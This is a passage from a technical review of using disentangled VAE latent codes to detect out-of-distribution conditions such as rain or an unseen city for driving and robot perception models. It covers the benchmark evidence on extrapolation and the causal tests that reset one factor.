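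If the researchers instead labelled the images by rain alone, 0.98 is as good as it looks, and only the statement about equal numbers is wrong. Their discussion of the latent codes supports this reading, because there they treat dry weather and heavy rain as the OOD values that dimension 3 separates. A separate result for each row of the table would show which labelling they used.

The difference affects what the car should do next. In the paper's example, the car should return control to a human driver on an unfamiliar type of road, but switch to a more cautious driving model in rain.

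### An AUROC below one half

Rahiminasab and colleagues compared their method with the β-VAE method, which picks its dimensions after training, the averaging method behind Ada-GVAE, and a method by Chen and Batmanghelich that learns from scores of how similar two images are. The last two perform much worse with several factors, so the researchers trained a separate network for each factor.

The table also shows how much information each reasoner's dimension carried about the factor in the training images. Each factor had two equally common values in training, so a dimension could carry at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about it. The last column is the factor's term in the MIG before averaging.

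| Factor | Method | AUROC | Information in the reasoner's dimension, as a share of ln 2 | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Logic-based VAE | 0.98 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Rain | β-VAE, chosen after training | 0.70 | 40% | 0 |
| Rain | Similarity scores | about 0.5 | 3% | 0.01 |
| Rain | Averaging | about 0.5 | 1% or less | 0 |
| City | Logic-based VAE | 0.89 | almost 100% | 0.97 |
| City | β-VAE, chosen after training | 0.25 | 22% | 0.01 |
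| City | Similarity scores | about 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.45 |
| City | Averaging | about 0.5 | 1% or less | 0 |

The β-VAE's AUROC of 0.25 for the city means that a random image from the new city looked more ordinary than a random image from a familiar city three times out of four. The score still contains information, because reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.75. However, an engineer would need images from the new city to know that the score needed reversing, and it might not need reversing for the next new city.

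Rahiminasab and colleagues attribute the 0.25 to choosing the wrong dimension. The β-VAE method had picked dimension 125 for the city, with 0.15 nats of information about it, while the most informative dimension, 49, had 0.16. That difference is too small to explain much. The method also picked dimension 125 for rain, so it could not have distinguished the two factors even with a better score.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the β-VAE. The researchers searched for β between 2 and 10 and chose 3.13, with 152 latent dimensions, whereas Ramakrishna and colleagues' best network had β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions, although on different images. All the figures also seem to come from single networks, so the random seed may account for part of the differences.

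### Knowing the training cities is not enough

The similarity method's city dimension carried 0.69 nats about the training cities, nearly the maximum, yet its AUROC on the new city was about 0.5. A dimension can carry that much information just by giving cities 3 and 4 different codes, so images from city 5 could still receive the same codes as images from either one.

The two measures are only loosely linked in the logic-based VAE's results. Its rain dimension carried only half of the available information about the training levels but had a higher AUROC than its city dimension. The codes for low and moderate rain may have overlapped, with those for dry weather and heavy rain falling outside both. The city dimension distinguished the training cities almost perfectly but did worse on a new city.

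The mutual information supports the isolation rule within the training range. The rain dimension carried only 0.02 nats of information about the city, and no other dimension carried more than 0.01 nats about the rain. Averaging the two normalised gaps gives a MIG of 0.74, compared with 0.007 for the β-VAE on the same images. This is strong evidence that the rules work as intended for the factor values in the training images. The adaptation rule applies only to those values, so it requires different codes for low and moderate rain but doesn't determine the code for heavy rain.

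### A smaller encoder

The logic-based VAE is slow on the small computers that robots and vehicles often use. In December 2025, Rahiminasab and colleagues described a compressed version, the disentangled distilled encoder. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher", here the encoder of a logic-based VAE. The student has fewer neurons in each layer but the same 30 latent dimensions, with rain still in dimension 3 and the city in dimension 6.

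The main loss measures how far the student's distribution for each image is from the teacher's. The paper calls it the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, which has no upper limit. The paper then maps this average to a bounded range because its theory requires a bounded loss.

Two constraints are meant to preserve the disentanglement. Both compare how well the student's distribution fits a code drawn from the teacher's:

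- **Adaptability:** in the rain dimension, the fit must be equally good for both images of a rain pair.
- **Isolation:** between the two images, the fit in the rain dimension must change by the same amount as the average fit in the other dimensions.

The permitted margin is 0.1 for the rain constraint and 0.0001 for the city constraint. While the student exceeds a margin, training increases the weight on that constraint.

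A student can meet the adaptability constraint without responding to rain. Suppose the teacher's codes for low and moderate rain are −1.5 and 1.5, and the student outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The squared error is 2.25 in each case, so the student meets the constraint exactly, although it has lost all the information about rain. The main loss would penalise this student heavily. Preserving the rain dimension therefore depends mostly on imitating the teacher, with the constraint as a secondary check.

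On the test images from 2022, the results at 50% compression were:

| | Teacher | Student with half the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, rain | 97% | about 86% |
| AUROC, city | 88% | about 80% |
| Model size | 12.4 MB | 4.37 MB |
| Time per image | 132 ms | 54 ms |

These times are for the main processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. The researchers avoided its graphics chip because another model might need it. Ramakrishna and colleagues' simulated car took a picture every 77 milliseconds, so on this hardware the student could keep up with such a camera but the teacher could not.

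The share of image pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 3% to 14% for the rain reasoner and from 12% to 20% for the city reasoner, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable as compression increased to 70% for rain and 50% for the city, which the researchers take as a sign that the constraints work. A comparison with a student of the same size distilled without the constraints would be a better test, but the paper doesn't include one.

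The teacher's AUROCs are within a percentage point of the 2022 originals, even though its encoder has five convolutional layers of different widths and the 2022 encoder had four. The earlier result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular network, but both networks used the same images.

### What the Rademacher bounds guarantee

The paper's title promises guarantees based on Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. If the class is too limited to fit noise, a low loss on the training data is probably not an accident, and the loss on new data from the same source should be similar. The paper's bound on the distillation loss has this form:

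expected loss ≤ training loss + 2χκΔ(1 + ν + Δ/L)ᴸ √(8.7d/m) + a smaller term

Here m is the number of training images, d the number of weights in the student and L its number of layers. The other terms are upper bounds on the size of an image (χ), the sensitivity of the loss (κ), the size of the initial weights (1 + ν) and the distance the weights move during training (Δ).

The appendix lists the values for the student at 50% compression: m = 3,000, d = 1,144,752, L = 7, χ = 2,519, κ = 3, 1 + ν = 4,899 and Δ = 15,920. The bracket raised to the seventh power is about 10²⁷, and the whole term is about 10³⁷. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about this student. Reducing the term below 1 with more data alone would take over 10⁷⁷ images.

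Bounds of this kind are often very loose for neural networks, though a future version could be tighter. Because the expected loss is an average over the training distribution, a tight bound would show that the student imitates the teacher on new images of low and moderate rain in the two familiar cities. It would not cover images of heavy rain or city 5, which are the ones that matter for a monitor.

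The theory assumes that the teacher is already disentangled and that the training images are independent, but frames from a moving car often aren't independent. The measured AUROCs are much better evidence than the bounds, since they at least come from images outside the training range.

### Follow-ups and missing comparisons

Neither method seems to have been independently replicated so far. The 2025 paper also adds less new evidence than its date suggests, because Rahiminasab's doctoral thesis (2024), *Disentangling latent space of variational autoencoder with distribution dependent guarantees*, already includes a distilled model with the same kind of constraints, and the 2025 experiments reuse the training and test groups from 2022. All the published scores therefore come from one simulator and cover two factors, two unseen levels of rain and one unseen city. No test image had rain between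 the low and moderate levels.

The closest follow-up, from the same laboratory, is *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision* (Das, Yuhas et al., 2024). Its method also reserves a dimension in advance, but trains it to increase with the intensity of a factor such as rain or darkness. Too much and too little rain should then appear at opposite ends of that dimension, whereas the adaptation rule only requires different levels to have different codes. The method needs intensity labels for a quarter of the training images.

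On CARLA, the method beat existing approaches by at least 15 points in F1 score and precision. Das and colleagues also tested it on Duckietown, a platform of small robot cars, with a different way of generating rain. This is some evidence that reserved dimensions work outside CARLA. However, they don't cite the logic-based VAE, so they probably didn't compare the two methods.

Real footage is likely to be harder. Simon and colleagues argue that VAEs succeed when the factors are well separated, as is typical of synthetic data, and fail when the factors depend on one another. Rahiminasab and colleagues made rain and city independent by using four equal groups, but some real cities are much rainier than others.

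Newer driving studies suggest how a test could be broadened. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) varies the scene, season, weather, time of day and nearby road users, and changes a chosen number of these factors at a time. The same design would show how often a monitor identifies the right factor, with separate results for one, two or three unusual factors. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location. Such pairs would also suit the isolation rule, because the two images would differ in little besides the factor of interest.

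The most important missing comparison is still with a network that predicts rain directly. Such networks exist for CARLA. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 500,000 images to predict six weather parameters, including precipitation, fog and cloudiness. For each image, their models output a probability distribution over possible weather instead of a single estimate.

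Halin and colleagues chose distributions over weather settings because two CARLA images can look almost identical even when their settings are very different. A monitor given only one such image can't reliably identify the weather, whether it uses a predictor or a latent code. If the image fits both dry weather and heavy rain, a single estimate that averages the two may fall within the familiar range and trigger no alarm. Distributions don't completely solve the problem, since all of Halin and colleagues' models were overconfident.

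Their models were also trained on the full range of rain, so the results don't show how a predictor behaves at rain levels it wasn't trained on. A fair comparison would train a predictor on the same 3,000 images of low and moderate rain, then test it on the dry and heavy-rain images that the logic-based VAE had to recognise.

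## What encoders do when a factor leaves its training range

According to premise 3, a factor's latent dimension leaves its usual values when the factor leaves its training range. The evidence from the monitors covers only a few unseen values, mostly in one simulator. Other researchers have tested encoders on many more, with mostly discouraging results. However, they usually measured how well one can predict a factor from the code, which isn't quite what a monitor relies on.

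### Seventeen approaches on four datasets

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest test, with more than 2,000 models trained using 17 approaches. Four approaches, including the β-VAE, Ada-GVAE and SlowVAE, learn a latent code with no labels or only weak supervision. Ten train a network directly on labels, and three fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) and CelebGlow, a new set of artificial faces that vary in smile, hair colour and age.

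For the latent-code models, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network, the readout, to predict the factor values from the ten-dimensional code. The other models predicted the factors from the pixels. Each dataset had four splits, with roughly 30% of the images for training:

- **Random:** training and test images come from the same distribution.
- **Composition:** training includes every value of each factor, but not every combination.
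- **Interpolation:** training skips some values inside each factor's range.
- **Extrapolation:** training omits the top of each range. On dSprites, for example, horizontal position runs from 0 to 31, and training stopped at 24.

The score is R², which equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the factor's variance over the whole dataset. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one whose squared error is as large as that variance scores 0. These are the average scores for five of the approaches:

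| Dataset | Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| MPI3D | Ada-GVAE | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| MPI3D | SlowVAE | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| MPI3D | Network trained on labels | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Shapes3D | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
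| Shapes3D | Ada-GVAE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Shapes3D | SlowVAE | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Shapes3D | Network trained on labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Shapes3D | ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

Extrapolation was poor on both datasets. Composition and interpolation worked well on Shapes3D but badly on MPI3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot, whereas in MPI3D it first has to find the robot arm.

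The composition split was also harder than its name suggests. On dSprites, every training image had at least one of three factors (orientation and the two position coordinates) near the bottom of its range, and every test image had all three higher up. A model could be trained on each value and still have little basis for combining them.

The table also compares disentangled codes with direct prediction, a comparison missing from the monitor papers. The plain network trained on labels had the same architecture as the VAEs' encoders, and the readouts used the same labels. On MPI3D, the plain network beat all four latent-code approaches on every split. On dSprites, SlowVAE had the best extrapolation score of all 17 approaches, at 0.67 against 0.58 for the plain network. But some dSprites rotations look identical, and when the researchers removed this ambiguity, the two scored about the same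 (0.77 and 0.78). So a disentangled code gave no general advantage in accuracy over direct prediction.

More disentangled codes tended to give better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63 between the DCI score and R². This correlation varied between datasets and splits, and it doesn't show that disentanglement caused the improvement.

### Predictions that stay in the familiar range

An average over all factors can't show which factor the models predicted badly, so Schott and colleagues selected test images with exactly one factor out of range and scored each factor separately. The models predicted the other factors about as accurately as on the random split, though with more variation. Most of the error came from the out-of-range factor.

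The accuracy of the other factors supports premise 2. If heavy rain doesn't disturb the brightness estimate, the monitor is less likely to attribute a failure in a storm to brightness. The result applies only when a single factor is out of range, and some factors reduced accuracy more than others. In MPI3D, changing the camera height moves everything else in the picture, and camera heights outside the training range greatly reduced overall accuracy.

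The errors on the out-of-range factor are bad news for premise 3. To describe them, Schott and colleagues computed the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

Nearly all the ratios were below 1, so the predictions were closer to the training mean than the true values were. The researchers conclude that models tend to predict values from the range they saw in training.

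Suppose a monitor's training images have between 0% and 50% rain, evenly spread, and the car meets 75% rain. If the encoder represents this as 48%, the reading is 23 points above the training mean of 25%, when it should be 50 points above, so r = 23/50 = 0.46. The brightness and city readings may still be accurate. But 48% is within the training range, so the rain reasoner raises no alarm, and the engineer concludes that the rain was normal. Combining many frames wouldn't solve the problem. A long run of such readings might eventually trigger an alarm, because only 4% of training images have 48% rain or more, but a real 48% shower would produce the same run.

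Some of the pull towards familiar values may come from the way the benchmark numbers its factors. Orientation on dSprites runs from 0 to 39 around a circle, and the training range stopped at 31. A shape at orientation 39 looks almost the same as one at 0, so 0 is a reasonable prediction. But because the training mean is 15.5, that prediction gives r = 15.5/23.5 = 0.66, which the benchmark counts as a failure to extrapolate. Hue is also circular. Circular numbering can't explain the errors for position or size, which don't wrap around, and rain is more like those factors.

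### A wrong prediction is not always a missed alarm

A prediction can be outside the training range even if its ratio is below 1. In the rain example, any prediction between 25% and 75% has a ratio below 1, but only those up to 50% are inside the training range. A prediction of 60% would be badly wrong and still trigger an alarm.

The readout is another complication, because a monitor normally uses the raw latent value. Suppose the rain dimension equals rain/25 − 1 during training, so its values run from −1 to 1, and an alarm sounds above 1. Here are four things that could happen at 75% rain:

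| Raw code | Readout | Predicted rain | r | Alarm from the raw code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Continues in a straight line | 48% | 0.46 | No |
| 1.3 | Continues in a straight line | 57.5% | 0.65 | Yes |
| 2 | Levels off at the training maximum | 50% | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | Continues in a straight line | 75% | 1 | Yes |

Predictions are poor in the first three cases, but the monitor fails only in the first. In the third, the encoder's output is correct, but the readout loses the information.

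Schott and colleagues tested whether their readout caused the errors by giving it the true factor values, sometimes with the sign reversed, instead of a learned code. It scored at least 0.996 on every split. The readout can therefore extrapolate if each latent dimension is simply a factor or its negative, which suggests that the errors come from the encoders. As the researchers note, the test doesn't cover codes that stretch or bend a factor's scale. A β-VAE can learn such a code, and a readout trained on 0–50% rain can't learn how the scale bends beyond 50%.

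The readout also combines all ten dimensions, which can hide problems in the raw code. It might predict heavy rain accurately from a dimension that the monitor ignores, in which case the rain reasoner would not detect it. It might also correct for a shift that rain caused in the brightness dimension. Accurate brightness predictions are therefore evidence of isolation, but they don't prove that the dimension a monitor reads is isolated.

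Schott and colleagues also plotted the ratios only for networks trained on labels, with or without pretraining. For the disentangled encoders, the evidence is their low R² scores, which don't show where the raw codes fell. The rain reasoner's AUROC of 0.98 in CARLA suggests that a raw dimension can leave its usual values, at least at the two unseen rain levels in that test. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt premise 3 as a general rule, but not to reject it for every encoder.

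### Shifts the encoder has already seen

Whether an encoder copes with an unusual input depends partly on whether the input is new to the encoder or only to the model reading its code. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*.

They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images of a robot finger and a coloured cube, half of them with pairs of images that differed in one factor. The seven factors were the finger's three joint angles and the cube's horizontal position (two coordinates), rotation and colour. They then trained predictors to read these factors from the code, and tested the predictors under two kinds of shift:

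| Shift | Encoder's training images | Predictor's training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the predictor only | Eight colours | Some of the eight colours | The rest of the eight colours |
| New to both | Eight colours | All eight colours | Four other colours, or photographs of a real robot |

When the encoder had seen the test colours, more disentangled codes gave clearly lower errors. The correlation was strong for predictors built from decision trees, which look at one latent dimension at a time, and mild for neural networks, which can untangle a mixed code themselves. With highly disentangled codes, errors were almost always very low. When the colours were new to the encoder too, the correlation was weaker. On real photographs, disentanglement made little difference.

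These errors are averages over the factors that had not shifted. When the cube had a new colour, for example, the researchers measured the errors on the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation, but not on its colour. The experiment therefore tests whether an unusual colour disturbs the other readings, which is premise 2. It doesn't show whether the colour dimension itself took an unusual value.

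The colour test was also fairly mild. The twelve hues were 30° apart on the colour circle, and the four unseen ones were 30°, 60°, 90° and 240°. Each lay between hues the encoder had seen, so none was beyond the end of a range.

Dittadi and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images reduced errors when the encoder was out of range. With noisy training, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis. Schott and colleagues found no significant gain in extrapolation from noise, blurring and similar changes to the training images. The results are compatible because Dittadi and colleagues left the shifted factor out of their error measurements. Noise may make an encoder less sensitive to irrelevant changes without helping it recognize larger values of a factor than those in the training images.

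A monitor could take advantage of the more favourable kind of shift. The perception model's training set determines whether an image is OOD, but the monitor's encoder can be trained on a different set. An engineer could train the encoder on all available footage, including storms, and then calibrate the alarm thresholds only on the scenes used to train the steering network. Heavy rain would then be familiar to the encoder but still trigger an alarm. This approach needs storm footage, though not necessarily a rain label for every image, and it would not help with conditions that nobody has filmed.

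### New combinations of familiar values

Other studies keep every factor within its range and change only the combinations. In Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, the researchers trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with three kinds of omission. On dSprites they were:

- **One small group of combinations:** small ellipses in one corner at certain angles, which is one of 243 groups.
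- **A whole range of combinations:** all squares on the right-hand side. Squares appeared on the left, and other shapes appeared on the right.
- **A range of values:** every shape on the right-hand side.

The models could reconstruct images from the small missing group, which closely resembled the training images. They failed in the other two cases, no matter how disentangled their codes were. The less disentangled models tended to reconstruct a square on the right as a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones produced a familiar shape there, such as an ellipse.

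The decoder was at least partly responsible for the failure. A decoder trained on the true factor values, with no encoder, still couldn't generate the missing combinations. A decoder failure alone wouldn't affect a monitor, which only reads the latent code.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found in *Lost in Latent Space* that the encoder failed too. They trained models to combine two images, for instance by taking the shape from one and the position and orientation from the other. The resulting codes were highly disentangled, so the researchers could see where each unseen combination should be in the latent space. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes of unseen combinations shifted and overlapped those of training images. On MPI3D, the codes shifted less but were more spread out.

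This evidence comes directly from the raw latent values, without a readout. It concerns combinations, for which no single factor is responsible under Ramakrishna and colleagues' definition, so it doesn't test premise 3. But it undermines one possible fix for that definition, checking whether each factor's value normally occurs with the values of the others. If the encoder represents a square on the right as an ellipse on the right, the code matches a combination from the training set and passes the check. Rain in a city that was always sunny during training could disappear from the code in the same way.

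Models based on symmetry do somewhat better. *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour* (Tonnaer, 2023) studied a VAE that represents each circular factor as a point on its own circle and learns from examples of known transformations. In one dataset, an arrow varied in orientation and hue, with increasingly large blocks of orientation and hue combinations missing from training.

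For small and medium blocks, the encoder placed the unseen arrows roughly in the positions that matched their orientation and hue. Toward the middle of the range of block sizes, the arrows' codes no longer aligned closely with the axes but kept their overall structure. With larger blocks, the codes began to overlap those of training images, as in the study by Montero and colleagues.

The decoder did worse. Tonnaer measured this with the AUROC of the VAE's likelihood bound. The goal was 0.5, because a model that had learned the factors properly would score new combinations as normal. On a simpler dataset of moving squares, the AUROC was far from 0.5 even when only the smallest block of combinations was left out of training. On dSprites, the model reconstructed squares in unseen positions as other shapes in the right place.

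An encoder that stays accurate when the decoder fails could be useful for a monitor. The poor likelihood or reconstruction would show that something about the image is new, while the code would correctly give the value of each factor. If every value were within its training range, the likely cause would be a new combination of values. But the encoder stayed accurate only for moderately sized gaps, and Tonnaer's model needed supervision on how the images had been transformed.

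The architecture can also affect whether an encoder misplaces combinations missing from its training data. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) compares an object-centric model, which represents objects separately, with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE. The training set contained twelve shapes, but four of them (the letters F, P, T and W) never appeared rotated by more than 180°. The object-centric model showed no sign of confusing the shape or rotation of the missing combinations, and its remaining errors came from the decoder. The Wasserstein autoencoder failed systematically, especially at rotations far from those it had seen.

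### When extrapolation is possible

The training data can determine what a new combination looks like if the factors affect the image in a sufficiently simple way. The easiest case is an additive decoder, where each factor makes its own contribution to every pixel:

x = g₁(rain) + g₂(brightness)

Suppose a patch of road has a pixel value of 20 in a dry, dark scene, 60 in a dry, bright one and 15 in a rainy, dark one. If rain also lowers the value by 5 in bright scenes, the patch must have a value of 55 in a rainy, bright scene, even if no training image shows that combination.

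If rain instead blocks a quarter of the light, the same three values fit, because 15 is three quarters of 20. But the rainy, bright scene then has a value of 45. Since both rules fit the training scenes, the prediction depends on an assumption about how the factors interact. Additivity is a poor assumption when one object hides another, because the front object replaces the pixels behind it.

A correct additive decoder can render the missing combinations, but the encoder may still encode them wrongly because it is a separate network that was never trained on such images. One remedy is to generate these images with the decoder and train the encoder to recover the codes that produced them. This works only if the decoder renders the combinations correctly. Montero and colleagues found that ordinary decoders don't, even when given perfect codes, and *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering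 of Disentangled Latents* reports similar failures in other generators.

*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) takes an algebraic approach to missing combinations, based on equivariance and a refined definition of disentanglement. Equivariance, which the symmetry-based definition requires, means that transforming the scene changes the code in a corresponding way. The paper reports that methods that instead try to make features the same across settings often bring only marginal gains.

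A value beyond the training range is harder to handle than a new combination of values seen in training. Under additivity, the effect of 75% rain, g₁(75), is added to the effect of brightness, but g₁(75) never appeared in training. Suppose haze raises a pixel's value by 0.4 for each percentage point of rain, up to 20 at 50% rain. At 75% rain, the effect might rise to 30 or stay at 20, and both possibilities fit all the training images. If the effect levels off in every pixel, 75% rain looks the same as 50% rain, and no encoder could distinguish them.

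Extrapolation therefore requires an assumption about how the factor's effect continues beyond the training range, and equivariance can provide one. If a fixed operation on the code represents 10° of rotation, applying it repeatedly gives codes for larger rotations than any in the training set. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust* (2026) describes networks that learn such operations from examples. When tested on rotated and shifted images of noisy handwritten digits, the networks could recognise digits in poses outside the training distribution.

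It is encouraging that the operations don't have to be specified by hand. But rotation and translation are unusually convenient because a given step has the same effect from any starting point. Going from 10% to 20% rain may change an image quite differently from going from 60% to 70%. The encoder's outputs must also follow the learned rule on images beyond the training range, and training only on images within that range doesn't guarantee this.

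### Pretrained encoders

Pretraining could help by showing a network many more conditions in advance. Schott and colleagues compared three networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet, and fine-tuned all the weights of the pretrained versions. The table gives their extrapolation scores, with the score without pretraining first:

| Network | MPI3D, photographs | MPI3D, synthetic images | Shapes3D |
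|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.68 → 0.35 |
| DenseNet | 0.07 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.34 | 0.49 → 0.53 |

Pretraining improved all three networks' scores on the photographs. Both ResNets did slightly worse with it on synthetic images of the same kind of scene, and considerably worse on Shapes3D. Each average covers only three training runs, and the pretrained DenseNet was so unstable that its score on the random split of the photographs was 0.44 ± 0.79. Pretraining on photographs may help mainly when the test images are also photographs.

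These networks are small by the standards of 2026. If an encoder is trained on a large share of the web's photographs, its training data probably includes many storms, so 75% rain might be within its range but still OOD for the steering network. Dittadi and colleagues got their best results in that situation, but with codes that were already highly disentangled. A general-purpose encoder has no dimension reserved for rain, so someone would still have to find which part of its code represents rain.

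## Testing whether the unusual factor caused the failure

Premise 5 is the step from "rain makes this image OOD" to "rain made the steering fail". Testing it requires evidence of how the steering network behaves with and without the rain. The monitors described so far don't collect that evidence.

### Predicting failures directly

One alternative is to predict the failure directly, without considering novelty. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for cases where YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, misses a person. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed one or more of the people in it.

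The KGFP monitor compares two descriptions of each image, one mainly from YOLOv8's internal features and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Small trainable networks convert each description into 64 numbers, and the safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training on labelled photographs makes the angle small when YOLOv8 found everyone and large when it missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so an input that neither YOLOv8 nor DINO represents meaningfully should trigger a warning by default.

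The researchers compared KGFP with three OOD detectors that use the same YOLOv8 features. They set each monitor's threshold to reject 5% of safe images by mistake, then measured the share of people YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The unusual images showed cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | AUROC for failures, ordinary photographs | AUROC for failures, unusual images | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, unusual images |
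|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM (OOD) | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM (OOD) | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Nearest neighbours (OOD) | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD detectors were barely better than chance. YOLOv8 missed more than a third of the people in these photographs, mostly in ones that didn't look unusual. Novelty predicted failure better on the unusual images, and the nearest-neighbour detector beat KGFP on handmade objects. But KGFP's overall lead on the unusual images was small, and YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in those that KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both kinds of image, which its results contradict.

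The comparison favours KGFP because it learned from failure labels and the OOD detectors didn't. A classifier trained on the same labels using only DINO's features reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs. Replacing KGFP's angle with an ordinary classifier gave 83.7%, so the angle adds little. Most of the gain seems to come from combining failure labels with YOLOv8's features, which a β-VAE trained on camera images doesn't use.

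KGFP doesn't identify a factor, and running it alongside a rain reasoner wouldn't show whether rain caused a failure. Suppose YOLOv8 misses a pedestrian in a storm because a van hides half of her. The rain reasoner correctly detects unusual rain and KGFP correctly predicts a miss, but the rain didn't cause the miss.

### Resetting one factor

A disentangled code with a decoder allows a more direct test:

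1. Encode the image on which the steering failed.
2. Decode the code without changing it, and run the steering network on this reconstruction.
3. Set the rain dimension to a value that is common in the training images, and leave the other dimensions alone.
4. Decode the edited code and run the steering network again.
5. Compare the steering errors from steps 2 and 4.

Step 2 controls for the changes that decoding makes to the image even when the code is unedited. The steering errors in this table are invented to show four possible outcomes.

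| Invented case | Original image | Unedited reconstruction | Rain reset | Brightness reset | Both reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is the cause | 9° | 8° | 2° | 8° | 2° |
| Decoding removes the problem | 9° | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| The factors fail only together | 9° | 8° | 1° | 1° | 1° |
| Either factor is enough | 9° | 8° | 8° | 8° | 1° |

When rain is the cause, resetting it reduces the steering error by 6°, and resetting the brightness has no effect. When decoding alone removes the error, perhaps because the decoder left out a smear on the lens, the test is inconclusive. An engineer who compared the edited image with the original would credit the rain reset with a 7° reduction, but the control, which is decoded without the edit, shows that the steering had already recovered.

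If the failure requires both factors, resetting either one corrects the steering. Each reset alone removes 7° of error, so the two improvements add up to 14°, but resetting both removes only 7°. If either factor alone can cause the failure, resetting one at a time changes nothing, and an engineer who ran only those tests would wrongly conclude that neither factor was a cause.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation that distinguish these last two cases. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements that reproduces the failure when all the others are absent. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents the failure. If rain and brightness cause the failure only together, the pair is the sufficient explanation and each factor alone is a necessary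 one. If either factor is enough to cause it, each alone is a sufficient explanation and the pair is the necessary one.

Yaacov and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that crashes among obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 didn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 did. For a car that has to choose a response, the necessary explanation, here obstacles 1 and 3, is more useful because it identifies what to change. Ten factors form 1,023 possible sets, so finding a necessary explanation can take many runs, and the researchers use an approximate search.

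The Shapley values described earlier don't show this distinction. They assign 3.5° to rain and 3.5° to brightness in both of the last two invented cases, even though correcting one factor solves the problem in the first case and has no effect in the second.

All of this requires the correct steering value, which a labelled test set provides. On the road that value is unknown, so we can measure only that the reset changed the steering, not whether the steering improved.

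### A version for robot arms

In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test without decoding an image. They studied OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their simulated scenes had up to three of six corruptions: changed lighting, a different table, a shifted viewpoint, an extra object, blur and fog.

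A separate risk model encodes the image and instruction into one part for the scene and one block for each corruption. Training pushes a block towards zero when its corruption is absent. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the researchers set the fog block to zero and recompute the predicted probability of failure:

effect of fog = predicted risk − predicted risk with the fog block at zero

If the result is negative, they report zero. The robot doesn't have to repeat the task.

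They compared these estimates with failure rates measured in 2,500 episodes per robot model. The table gives the average error of the estimated effects, where 0.1 means ten percentage points of risk.

| Method | OpenVLA, one corruption | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one corruption | π0.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scene and corruption codes | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| One model without the separation | 0.416 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
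| Best general-purpose vision-language model | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.252 |

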